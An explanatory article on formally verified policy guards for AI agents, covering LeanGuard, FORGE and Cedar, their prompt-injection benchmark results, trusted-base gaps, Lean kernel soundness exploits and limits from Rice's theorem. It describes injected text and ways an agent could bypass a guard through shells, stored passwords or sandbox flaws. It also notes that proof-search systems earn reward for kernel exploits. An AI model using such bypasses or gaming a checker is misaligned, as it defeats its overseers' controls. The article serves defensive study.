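`allow ⇔ some permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds, and no rule causes an error`

A policy for the refund agent could permit the refund tool only if the order belongs to the customer and a person approves any amount above 100 euros. LeanGuard refuses by default, so it blocks any tool the policy doesn't explicitly permit, even if nobody thought to forbid it.

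The condition about errors prevents missing or malformed data from satisfying a rule. For example, a rule might allow a refund only if the shop has not already refunded the order. If the refund record is missing, a carelessly written program might treat "already refunded" as false and allow the refund. LeanGuard treats the missing record as an error and blocks the call, and it does the same for malformed data.

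Three operators let a rule refer to the past.

| Operator | Meaning | Example for refunds |
|---|---|---|
| PREVIOUS | The preceding relevant event met a condition | The last event about this order was a lookup |
| ONCE | Some earlier event met a condition | The agent has looked up this order |
| SINCE | A condition has held ever since some event | The order has not changed since the customer confirmed the refund |

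Each operator can have a time limit and a scope, such as a single customer or order. If the scope is one order, looking up a different order doesn't count.

### What the theorem guarantees

The code that evaluates these operators could be wrong. For example, a rule might require a confirmation in the last 10 minutes and a lookup at most 10 minutes before that confirmation. If the customer confirmed 8 minutes ago and the lookup was 15 minutes ago, the rule holds, because the lookup came 7 minutes before the confirmation. An evaluator that measured both limits from the present would wrongly treat the rule as broken.

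To rule out such errors, Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of policies a second time, using a Lean library for temporal logic. The library's operators refer to later events in a sequence, so the researchers ordered the history from newest to oldest. "A lookup happened once" then becomes "a lookup eventually appears", and SINCE becomes "until". They proved that, for every formula and every history, the evaluator returns true exactly when the reversed history satisfies the formula. They also extended the proof to the whole decision, including the condition about errors. Brede and Botta's proof that `val` equals `val′` has a similar purpose.

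Lean checks these proofs when someone builds the policy, so LeanGuard doesn't have to prove anything while the agent is running. The theorem is that if LeanGuard allows a call, the call, the supplied facts and the history satisfy the policy.

This theorem guarantees something about the shop only if the supplied facts match the real state of its systems and every call with consequences passes through LeanGuard.

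Much of LeanGuard's design supports the condition about facts. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so an attacker gains nothing by planting a note there saying that the customer has already approved the action. Each confirmation is valid only once, for one action with exact arguments. But the theorem starts from a stored record of the confirmation, so the proof does not cover how a conversation is turned into that record.

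### Results on two benchmarks

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen language models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. In the benchmark τ²-bench, the agents handled 278 tasks for simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. The Lean policies had 45 rules in 583 lines. A language model drafted them from the benchmark's written policies, and people corrected the drafts.

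The other benchmark, DTap, tests prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. In the table, "with LeanGuard" means the agent also received a hint and the rule the call had broken whenever LeanGuard blocked a call.

| Benchmark | Measure | Without a guard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Forbidden calls that ran and changed something | At least 33 | 0 |
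| τ²-bench | Tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| τ²-bench | Episodes that a model judge flagged | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| DTap | Successful direct injections | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap | Successful indirect injections | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap | Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The researchers found the 33 forbidden calls by replaying the unguarded runs through the policy. The true number may be higher, because a replay can't show whether the customer would have confirmed. Most of the 33 broke a rule about the order of events or the current state of a booking or account.

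LeanGuard's score of zero follows from its design, because it runs only calls that the policy allows, and a call counts as forbidden only if the policy denies it. A bug-free evaluator without a proof would also have scored zero. The experiment therefore shows the effect of enforcing the policy, but not the added value of the theorem, which rules out one way that enforcement could fail.

On τ²-bench, the small drop in completed tasks was not statistically significant. When LeanGuard blocked calls without an explanation, completion fell further, to 68.9 percent, and this drop was significant. Agents that received the rule and the hint met the missing requirement and successfully resent the call 48 times, compared with 34 times without them.

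On DTap, LeanGuard's protection also stopped agents from completing many harmless tasks, because the set-up let them read the customer's records and public data but not change anything. They couldn't book a trip or place a trade, for example, and success on harmless tasks fell to zero in travel, finance and law. In medicine, LeanGuard blocked patient registration, and those blocks account for about half of all the harmless tasks that agents solved only without the guard. The phone company's tasks rarely required changes, so success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75 percent, while the success rate of direct injections fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent.

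Sankar and colleagues treat the zero attack rates in areas that depend on changes as an upper limit on the protection. A policy with no permits would block every call and still satisfy the theorem. A fairer test would give agents the permissions their harmless tasks need and then measure the attack rates again.

### Why some failures remain

The judge, the largest of the tested models, flagged 97 calls in 88 τ²-bench episodes, or 6.5 percent of the episodes. LeanGuard had allowed every call in these episodes, so none of the calls broke the Lean policy. Sankar and colleagues sorted the flagged calls by reason.

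For 60 calls, the policy had a relevant rule, but LeanGuard and the judge relied on different evidence. In 38 of these, LeanGuard had a recorded confirmation, while the judge, which read only the dialogue, concluded the customer had not agreed. In the other 22, LeanGuard used facts unavailable to the judge, for instance that a customer who wanted roaming was abroad. Another 34 calls involved matters the policy had no rule for, such as handing the customer to a human agent too early. The remaining three only read data.

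The judge was sometimes right about the confirmations. A separate language model simulated the confirmation screen, and it sometimes recorded an approval incorrectly, in one case by omitting the customer's limit on the payment. The theorem still held in such cases, but its condition that the facts be accurate was not met.

On DTap, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard. It allowed no calls that changed anything in these episodes, and in 158 of them it allowed no calls at all. The harm was in the reply to the user, which contained, for example, a wrong bill amount, a false reason for requesting passport details, or a manipulated diagnosis. The success rate of attacks that the benchmark judged by the reply alone fell only from 41.0 to 30.2 percent.

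A shop could also treat sending a reply as a tool call and check it. A rule could require any bill amount in the reply to match the database. But a rule against manipulated diagnoses would need a formal definition of a correct diagnosis, which is as hard to write as a formal definition of a helpful answer.

### Rules about where information came from

Some calls are harmful only because of what the agent read earlier. An agent may reasonably email a summary of a public document to an outsider. The same call is dangerous if the agent has also read a confidential file and a document with planted instructions. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, a guard that records which events may have influenced which others. Its rules are in Datalog, a logical language from database research:

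`Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e)`

`Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f)`

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)`

The first two lines define an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. The last line blocks a message to an outsider if the message is tainted and depends on secret data. A similar pair of rules defines `HasSecret`. Datalog evaluation on a finite set of facts always finishes with a single answer, so the guard will reach a decision.

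Palumbo and colleagues state a guarantee for FORGE with the same two conditions as LeanGuard's, but they base it on the system's design instead of a machine-checked proof. FORGE intercepts each action, queries the Datalog engine and runs the action only if the engine doesn't deny it. No proof assistant checks this code, so a bug in it could break the guarantee. Unlike LeanGuard, FORGE lets the operator choose whether to allow an action that no rule covers.

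On AgentDojo, another benchmark for prompt injection, Palumbo and colleagues first repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results. With only this defence, 14.1 percent of attacks succeeded. Adding FORGE reduced this to 0.9 percent, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 83.7 to 62.5 percent. In the remaining successful attacks, either the harmful call was blocked but the benchmark still counted the attempt, or the harm was in the agent's final reply and involved no harmful call.

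A stricter policy, which blocks consequential calls whenever the agent's context contains untrusted text, allowed 0.6 percent of attacks but only 33.2 percent of harmless tasks. FORGE treats a model's output as dependent on every message in its context, so a single untrusted document counts as affecting everything the agent does afterwards. The more useful policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where the action's target came from.

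### Cedar's proved model and tested program

Amazon's authorisation language Cedar falls between languages with a proved evaluator and those with an unproved one. Its policies are permits and forbids, and like LeanGuard it refuses requests by default. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe a model of the language in 1,673 lines of Lean, with 5,714 lines of proofs. Brooker and Desai's account concerned a Dafny version. Disselkoen and colleagues proved, among other properties, that a satisfied forbid always overrides a permit, that a request needs at least one satisfied permit to be allowed, and that the order of the policies doesn't matter.

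The Rust production version is about nine times as long as the Lean model, and the engineers check it only by comparing its answers with the model's on millions of random inputs every day. They also test the parser, which has no Lean model. They found four bugs through proofs and 21 through testing.

Proof and random testing catch different mistakes. Random testing missed a bug that could make the policy validator run forever, because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare. The engineers found it when they had to prove that the validator always finishes. Random testing also missed an error in how the Rust program handled group membership. The Lean model handled it correctly, so a proof about the model could not reveal the error.

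Unlike LeanGuard, Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error. Suppose one policy permits refunds below 500 euros and another forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. If the order's date is missing, the forbid causes an error, and a refund below 500 euros goes through, however old the order is. The theorem about forbids still holds, because a forbid that causes an error does not count as satisfied. A validator can rule out these errors in advance. Disselkoen and colleagues proved a model of the validator correct, but the proof covers only requests that contain the data the policy's author declared.

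Since March 2026, Amazon's cloud customers have been able to use Cedar with agents (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each tool call against the customer's Cedar policies. Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, so a rule that depends on the total of earlier refunds works only if other software supplies that total with the request.

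This simplicity makes it possible to analyse the policies themselves. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a discount rule that applies to orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, and so to every order. An automated analysis can detect this, as well as permit rules that never apply and changes that make a policy more permissive. These checks are especially useful because customers can have a language model draft policies from plain English. But if the draft sets the refund limit at 1,000 euros instead of 100, the policy is still consistent, and only someone who knows what limit the shop intended can notice the mistake.

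### A policy in Lean is not a proved guard

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol for financial firms. An AI system called Aristotle translates the firm's rules from English into Lean. When an agent proposes a trade, the protocol treats "this trade satisfies the rules" as a conjecture and allows the trade only if Lean's kernel accepts a proof of it.

With this approach, another program has to find a proof for every action, and a failed search doesn't show that the trade breaks a rule. To support the promise of decisions within microseconds, Rashie cites a measurement from Cedar, where the Lean model runs as a program and doesn't search for proofs. Sankar and colleagues did have Lean search for proofs that an edited version of a blocked call would be allowed. The search typically took 2 milliseconds, and checking the result took another 8. LeanGuard's normal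 decisions don't need this search because one theorem covers all of them.

The larger difference is in what has been proved. Rashie's paper presents a design without experiments, and it contains no theorem about the gateway that intercepts trades and translates them into conjectures. Suppose a rule limits each trade to 10 percent of the capital available that day, but the translation uses the firm's total capital. Lean would accept the definition, and its kernel, working correctly, would approve trades that exceed the real limit. Rashie acknowledges that a faulty or manipulated translation can authorise a violation, and suggests fixing the meaning of each financial term in advance. The paper still concludes that firms would become "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations", which doesn't follow.

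LeanGuard's policies could contain the same mistake. If the refund policy limits each refund to 100 euros, an agent can pay out two refunds of 60 euros on one order, and the theorem holds for both calls. LeanGuard's advantage over the Lean-Agent Protocol is that a proof connects the decision code to the meaning of the policy, so reviewers can concentrate on the rules and the facts supplied to the policy.

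*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses Lean, but applies it to an agent's task described as a graph of steps. Each step has a contract that states what it needs and what it should produce, and Lean checks that every step's needs follow from what earlier steps should have produced. For example, it detects a step that reads an order number that no earlier step supplies.

The proof assumes that the language model fulfils the contract at every step, whereas containment verification assumes nothing about the model. A plan can therefore pass the proof check even if the model later supplies the wrong order number. For this reason, Wang and colleagues also check the record of each run afterwards, partly with another language model as judge. On programming tasks and questions about research papers, workflows that passed Lean's check did about 12 percent better on average than those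 that failed. The method helps find badly designed workflows, but it does not stop a harmful call.

### Every action has to pass through the guard

All the guards in this section work only if the agent cannot act without going through them. Suppose the shop gives the refund agent a command line to produce sales reports. If the same computer stores the password for the payment system, the agent can write a program that pays a customer directly. This payment bypasses the refund tool's guard, so the theorem about the guard remains true but does not cover the payment.

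Existing systems cover only the actions that pass through their checks. FORGE intercepts tool calls and the common libraries for web requests, but not raw network connections. Amazon's gateway checks only the traffic that customers route through it. Moon and Varshney's theorem does not cover direct access to files or the network, or faults in the operating system, so they also recommend running the agent in a sandbox.

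Putting the command line behind the guard is not enough by itself, because the guard then checks a single action, "run this command", whose effects could be almost anything. Moon and Varshney warn that the guarantee is then only as strong as the restrictions on that action. LeanGuard blocks any call whose effects it cannot determine, and in the DTap tests this stopped 2,728 shell commands. Agents that worked with files completed 22.2 percent of their harmless tasks without the guard and 3.0 percent with it. A designer can avoid much of this drop by offering narrow tools, such as "produce the sales report for this month", whose effects a rule can describe.

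Errors can also occur before a request reaches the guard, because other software has to translate the request into the guard's terms. OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a component that matches web requests to Cedar actions and that attackers could bypass by manipulating the web address. OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) describes a flaw in the software that connects Java programs to Cedar, which could change one type of data into another while passing it on. Neither flaw was in the part of Cedar that the engineers had modelled in Lean.

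An agent that bypasses FORGE can do less if it has no passwords. FORGE can add the password to a web request after approving the request, so the agent never needs to hold the password. If the payment system accepts only requests with that password, an agent that reaches the system by another route still cannot issue a refund.

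## What must still be trusted once a proof has been checked

The two flaws in the software around Cedar were both in its trusted base, so they did not contradict any theorem about Cedar. The trusted base is everything unproved that must be right for a checked proof to apply to the running system. The Ethereum Foundation lists the trusted base of SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The list includes the formal description of the processor, the tools that translate this description and SP1's own rules into Lean, the theorem statements and any axioms. A program that runs in Lean also depends on Lean's runtime, the support code that manages the program's memory.

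Even if an engineer has proved that the refund agent's guard blocks every unapproved refund above 100 euros, the shop could still pay one out. For example, a memory chip could be faulty, or the definition of "refund" could be careless.

### Hardware, operating system, compiler and parser

In 1994 Intel's Pentium processors got some divisions wrong because a lookup table on the chip lacked a few entries. Researchers showed in 2014 that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip could flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. If the guard stores its limit of 100 euros as a binary number and the bit worth 1,024 flips, its code will still work as written but will enforce a limit of 1,124 euros.

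The operating system has to keep other programs away from the guard. Project Zero (2025), Google's security research team, found a memory bug in a Linux feature for passing messages between programs. Chrome doesn't use this feature, but the sandbox in which it runs code from web pages still allowed access to it, so malicious code inside the sandbox could attack the operating system. An agent in a sandbox with a similar flaw could bypass its guard.

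A compiler can turn a source program that has been proved correct into an incorrect binary. Several recent projects avoid this risk by proving theorems about the binary itself, so the compiler need not be trusted. They must instead trust a formal model of the processor and of Linux. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers this a good trade because machine instructions are presumably simpler to describe than a programming language, but still calls the trusted part huge.

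The assumptions behind such a model can be very specific. The security firm Zellic proved a theorem about complete runs of a Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the theorem assumes the processor matches the one in the developers' test machine, Linux never refuses a request for memory, and nothing outside interferes with the program. The theorem describes how every run that reaches the program's main function ends, but it allows a run to crash or get stuck earlier, while the standard library is starting up. Much of the difficulty comes from that start-up code. Its routine for comparing two strings has 316 instructions, compared with 14 in a simpler library compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design.

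Input parsers are a common gap. The blog kirancodes.me describes lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean with proofs about compression and decompression. The module that reads archive headers had no theorems, and it requested as much memory as the untrusted file specified without checking the size. The blog also reports a worse bug in the C++ function that Lean's runtime uses to allocate certain arrays. No theorem about a Lean program covers that function, so the bug could affect a guard written in Lean however good its proofs were.

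### Lean's bad July

In July 2026, AI systems were helping people sneak invalid proofs past proof checkers. Seven months earlier, in *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) had welcomed AI-written proofs partly because he thought this was virtually impossible.

On 22 July 2026 Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, where there were already more direct ways to cheat. A more serious bug came to light on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which states that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1. According to Openwall (2026), both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written kernel, accepted the file.

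The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, which are data types built from containers of themselves, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. For some of these types, the kernel skipped part of the type check. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the account by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after his report.

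The usual precautions would not have caught this file. A proof of `False` made this way depends on no axioms, as Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* records, so `#print axioms` shows nothing suspicious. Lean's recommended tool for untrusted proofs, comparator, compares the proved statement with one that someone wrote separately, but Lean (2026) confirmed that the bug worked even with comparator. Nanoda did not have this bug, but it accepted the file because Kumar had combined the exploit with an unrelated bug in nanoda, which others had found independently. A later Lean release lists several more soundness fixes, some for bugs that would get past comparator unless the user also ran an external kernel.

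Openwall quotes de Moura as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" and that this would keep happening. That seems right, but the risk is in automated search. A system rewarded whenever the kernel accepts its file gets the same reward for an exploit as for a valid proof. A person trying to prove a true theorem about a planner is very unlikely to stumble on a trick with nested types. Running a second and third kernel with separate code helps, since an invalid proof then has to get past all of them. Kumar's file shows that this is possible, though it took two bugs at once.

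Axioms can introduce errors even when the kernel works. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short "proof" that relies on a bug in one of Lean's functions for cutting up strings. The proof uses `native_decide`, a shortcut that compiles a claim, runs it and adds the result as an axiom. This adds the compiler and all the compiled code to the trusted base. If the compiled function gives a different answer from its logical definition, Lean can prove both answers, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from the contradiction. In this case the list of axioms shows that the proof used the shortcut, so people who rely on a proof should read that list.

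### Reading "checked in Lean"

In a November 2026 post for people who have to judge claims of machine-checked proofs, Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind Xena, first asks whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. The difficulty is often in the definitions. One Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard mathematics library, not counting any proof. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the crucial ones carefully.

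He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. This makes sense for a classification, which gives an exact list of groups, so a mistake in a definition would probably make the theorem false. The same reasoning doesn't apply to safety properties. If an engineer defines "refund" too narrowly, the theorem that the guard stops large refunds becomes easier to prove.

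Buzzard also asks whether the code compiles, which can be difficult to check for a large proof. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He would not vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

### Where the bugs were in verified systems

How often do these gaps matter in practice? The best evidence comes from people who attacked verified software with the ordinary tools of testing.

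CompCert is a C compiler with a proof in Rocq that the compiled program behaves like the source program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested it against other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs whose results the language standard fully determines, so if two compilers produced programs with different outputs, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years, they reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning.

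Yang and colleagues found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's front end, which had no proof at the time. Two more came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, but the assembler caught both. The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, where other compilers had many. After the developers fixed the front end, about six CPU-years of further testing found no more wrong code.

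*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Code review and testing found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the thin unverified layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered. A toolkit that tests the boundary between proved and unproved code could detect 13 of the 16 automatically.

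seL4 is an operating system kernel, the code that separates programs from one another. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that testing and ordinary use had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and that the proof then revealed another 144. Their theorem assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, some hand-written assembly and the hardware were correct. Later work extended it to the binary, which removed the compiler from the list.

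The HACMS programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, used seL4 and other methods to rebuild the software of several vehicles. It then hired a red team of professional attackers to break in. They had six weeks and the full source code for a quadcopter, and found no way in. On Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter, they started with control of the Linux system that ran the camera but could not reach the flight controls. These results are impressive, but they don't isolate the effect of proof, because the engineers also used memory-safe languages and separated components more strictly, and because six weeks without a break-in is itself a kind of test result.

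Almost all the known bugs were in the specification or at the edges of the proved part, which is a better record than sceptics usually admit. A team with a verified planner should therefore spend its testing budget on the code that reads problem files and sends out actions. But that record comes from systems that experts wrote over many years, with their reputations at stake. Keles points out that readers could assume the CompCert and seL4 teams had not proved something trivial, and that other researchers then checked the work and built on it. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, and the number of reviewers has not grown nearly as much.

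### 239 proofs in a few weeks

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a joint project with the company Theorem that shows how much the cost of verification has changed. The project began with fuzz tests from a large public collection. These are small programs that feed random inputs to a library and check whether it crashes, so each one implicitly specifies that the library should not crash. Anthropic restated this specification as a theorem about every input below a set size, and Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq.

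EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The work took a few weeks. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

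The theorems are much weaker than seL4's, which cover everything the kernel's specification requires. For example, an image decoder that returned a black picture for every file would satisfy them, because it would never crash. The model also describes a single-threaded program, linked into one self-contained file, on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge, in a passage that Leip quotes, that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with a different standard library, so the binary on the shop's server is usually not the one the theorem covers. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the theorem covers only the patched version. Anthropic has published the trusted components and the specifications for the targets it failed to prove, and has invited others to check them.

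Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code is meant for proving stronger properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used it to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, for instance that an attacker who breaks in today cannot read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to read. The trusted specifications and the description of the processor, which somebody must read, take up about 26,000 lines, or one for every 250 lines of proof. This is a very good ratio, but at 50 lines to a page the trusted part still fills more than 500 pages.

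### True, checked and empty

A theorem of the form "if A, then B" is vacuous if A can never be true, because the theorem then holds whatever B is. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give an example from the benchmark FaithformBench in *The proof is in the spec*. A translation program had to write the false claim "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45) in Lean. It made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so Lean can prove the false claim.

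The same thing could happen to the refund guard. Suppose an AI system declares the refund amount as a whole number from 0 to 100 because the shop's instructions mention that range. No refund in the model can then exceed 100, so the theorem "every refund above 100 euros has an approval" holds for any guard, even one that allows every refund. But in production, the payment system accepts any amount.

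An unfaithful statement may have content but describe the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that got 89.5 percent of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean, though only 60.5 percent were faithful. Formal models of existing software have the same problem. When asked for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database for coordinating servers, Claude essentially returned the textbook description of the protocol that Etcd is based on. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by several leading AI systems scored near 100 percent on syntax but only about 46 percent on agreement with the real program.

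There are several ways to catch these faults, and most of them are cheap:

- Ask for an example that satisfies all the assumptions. For the refund theorem, this would have to be a refund above 100 euros, and the attempt to write one would fail at once.
- Plant a bug and run the proof again. If the guard approves everything and the theorem still holds, the theorem is useless.
- Try the specification on answers that are known to be wrong, such as the sum of a list where the largest element is wanted.
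- Run the formal model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results.

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) applies the last method to the standard implementation of Python. AI agents translate its functions into Lean line by line. Before attempting any proof about a translation, they compare its results with those of real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. A second agent must then accept the work. So far 4,071 functions have passed, about 16 percent of the relevant code, and the work has led to 418 bug reports. These reports are useful even if the formal model is flawed, because a developer can confirm each one by running the program.

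None of these checks catches every error. Tests of a model miss rare inputs, as Cedar's engineers found, and Moon and Varshney's extra checks did not detect their empty safety condition. A second language model is also an unreliable judge. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, language models missed a quarter of the faulty specifications written for a tool that verifies Rust code.

### Is specification now the bottleneck?

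Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and about which model. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but independent evidence supports the claim that proofs are getting easier. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave language models 423 specifications already written in Lean and asked for code with a proof. GPT-5.4 solved 95 percent of the tasks with up to 50 calls per task.

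The other half, that AI is bad at specifications, is less clear. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had Claude write specifications from English descriptions and judged 98.8 percent of them arguably valid. An automated test of equivalence with the benchmark's own specifications accepted 81.3 percent. So about one in six counted as valid only because someone judged that a different specification was also acceptable. These were individual programming problems that came with descriptions. To describe a concurrent queue, someone must first decide whether memory can run out, which operations can be interrupted and what order the items must keep.

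The claim therefore seems right for large systems and for anything close to a user, where people often disagree about what correct behaviour would be. It is overstated for small functions. Finding proofs also remains difficult, since Anthropic still had targets it could not prove. A short specification can still be wrong, as Botta and colleagues' planning objective was. People can now choose to read definitions in the time they used to spend on proofs.

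### What cheap proofs could do for an agent

Planners and guards are among the best candidates for proof because many of them already have a specification. Botta and colleagues' slow, verified planner can serve as the specification for their fast, unproved one, since the two should agree on every finite problem. Cedar's Lean model could likewise serve as the specification for the Rust program that customers use. Trying to prove the model and the program equivalent would have exposed the error in group membership that random testing missed.

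There is also no correctness proof for the parsers in front of Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's solvers, the Python guard in Prebet and colleagues' motorway tests, or the code FORGE uses to intercept an agent's actions. Someone would have to write down what each should do, but that is easier than defining a pedestrian. Certificates let developers rewrite a solver without redoing its proof, but this advantage matters less if proofs become easy to produce. If an AI system can redo the proof overnight, the delivery robot could have a verified solver that is also fast.

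The same methods can cover the code around the learned component's weights. Engineers could prove that the robot's image decoder never crashes. They could also prove that the program running the network computes exactly what its weights and the processor's rounding rules prescribe, which would deal with attacks that exploit rounding. But a proof about the weights themselves would need a formal statement of what to prove, and nobody can write the one that matters. Where a partial statement exists, such as robustness to small changes, it is often false for the network in question and so cannot be proved. If the weights turn a picture of a pedestrian into the label "empty street", a fully verified program will still pass that label to the planner.

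## What no checker can prove in general, and agents that change themselves

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no single checker can decide, for every program, whether it is safe. This limit applies to checking programs that agents write, even if AI systems can write proofs easily. Some papers from 2026 draw much broader conclusions about AI from this theorem and related ones, and not all of those conclusions hold.

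### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about properties of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. It is that, for any such property, no checker can always stop and correctly determine whether a program has it, whatever program it is given.

The proof starts from the halting problem. Suppose a program H could tell whether any given program eventually stops. Someone could then write a program that runs H on its own code, then runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about this program, so H cannot exist.

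Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program ever pays a refund above 100 euros without approval. For any program m, we can write a new program that runs m with its payments switched off and, if m stops, pays a 1,000-euro refund without approval. The new program breaks the rule exactly when m stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The same argument works for other properties if the refund is replaced with behaviour that changes the checker's answer.

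*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a very short program that goes through the even numbers greater than 2 and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a checker that could decide whether any program is safe would have to settle the conjecture. Running the program for a million steps revealed nothing wrong.

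Rice's theorem is about deciding a property for all programs, which engineers rarely need to do. They can choose which program to write, and write it so that they know why it works, as with the function that returns the largest element of a list. The theorem doesn't prevent them from writing a proof along with such a program, or a kernel from checking that proof. If they can't prove one version safe, they can write another.

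### Rulebooks

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper with no time limit. A rulebook here is a finite set of rules under which every accepted program has a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. The theorem covers three requirements: a program must never perform a forbidden action, its published output must not depend on a secret, and it must eventually answer every request.

For the first requirement, a rulebook can list exactly the unsafe programs, because running one for long enough exposes it, but no rulebook can list exactly the safe ones. For the other two requirements, no rulebook can list exactly the compliant programs or exactly the violating ones. The proof assumes that programs can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory, and that the requirement concerns visible behaviour.

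Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that a given rulebook misses:

"Search for a certificate by which this rulebook accepts me. If you find one, perform the forbidden action."

Consider a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under a given rulebook and misbehaves if it finds one. If the rulebook accepted this program, the search would succeed and the program would misbehave. A sound rulebook, which accepts only safe programs, therefore never accepts it, so the search never ends and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code. Anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound can see that the program is safe and add it to a second rulebook, but the same construction then produces another safe program that the second rulebook never accepts.

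A time limit makes the question decidable, since the checker can run the program until the limit. But if the checker were much faster than that, a program could run it on its own code within the limit and then do the opposite of what it predicted. A checker that is always right must therefore take about as long on some programs as running them would.

None of this prevents certification when the designer is free to reject programs. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can do its job whenever some checkable list includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. Linux's eBPF verifier works this way, admitting extensions to the operating system only if it can prove them safe.

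### Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for a limit that depends on how much information a single case contains. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Here x records one interaction: the input, the system's output and the policy. The theorem is that a sound verifier, for all large enough n, cannot prove any statement of the form

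`x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n`

Suppose it could prove K(x) > n for some x and some large n. A short program could search through all proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, then print the x in it. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log n bits. For large n, the program is shorter than n bits, which contradicts K(x) > n. Gregory Chaitin published the underlying argument in 1974.

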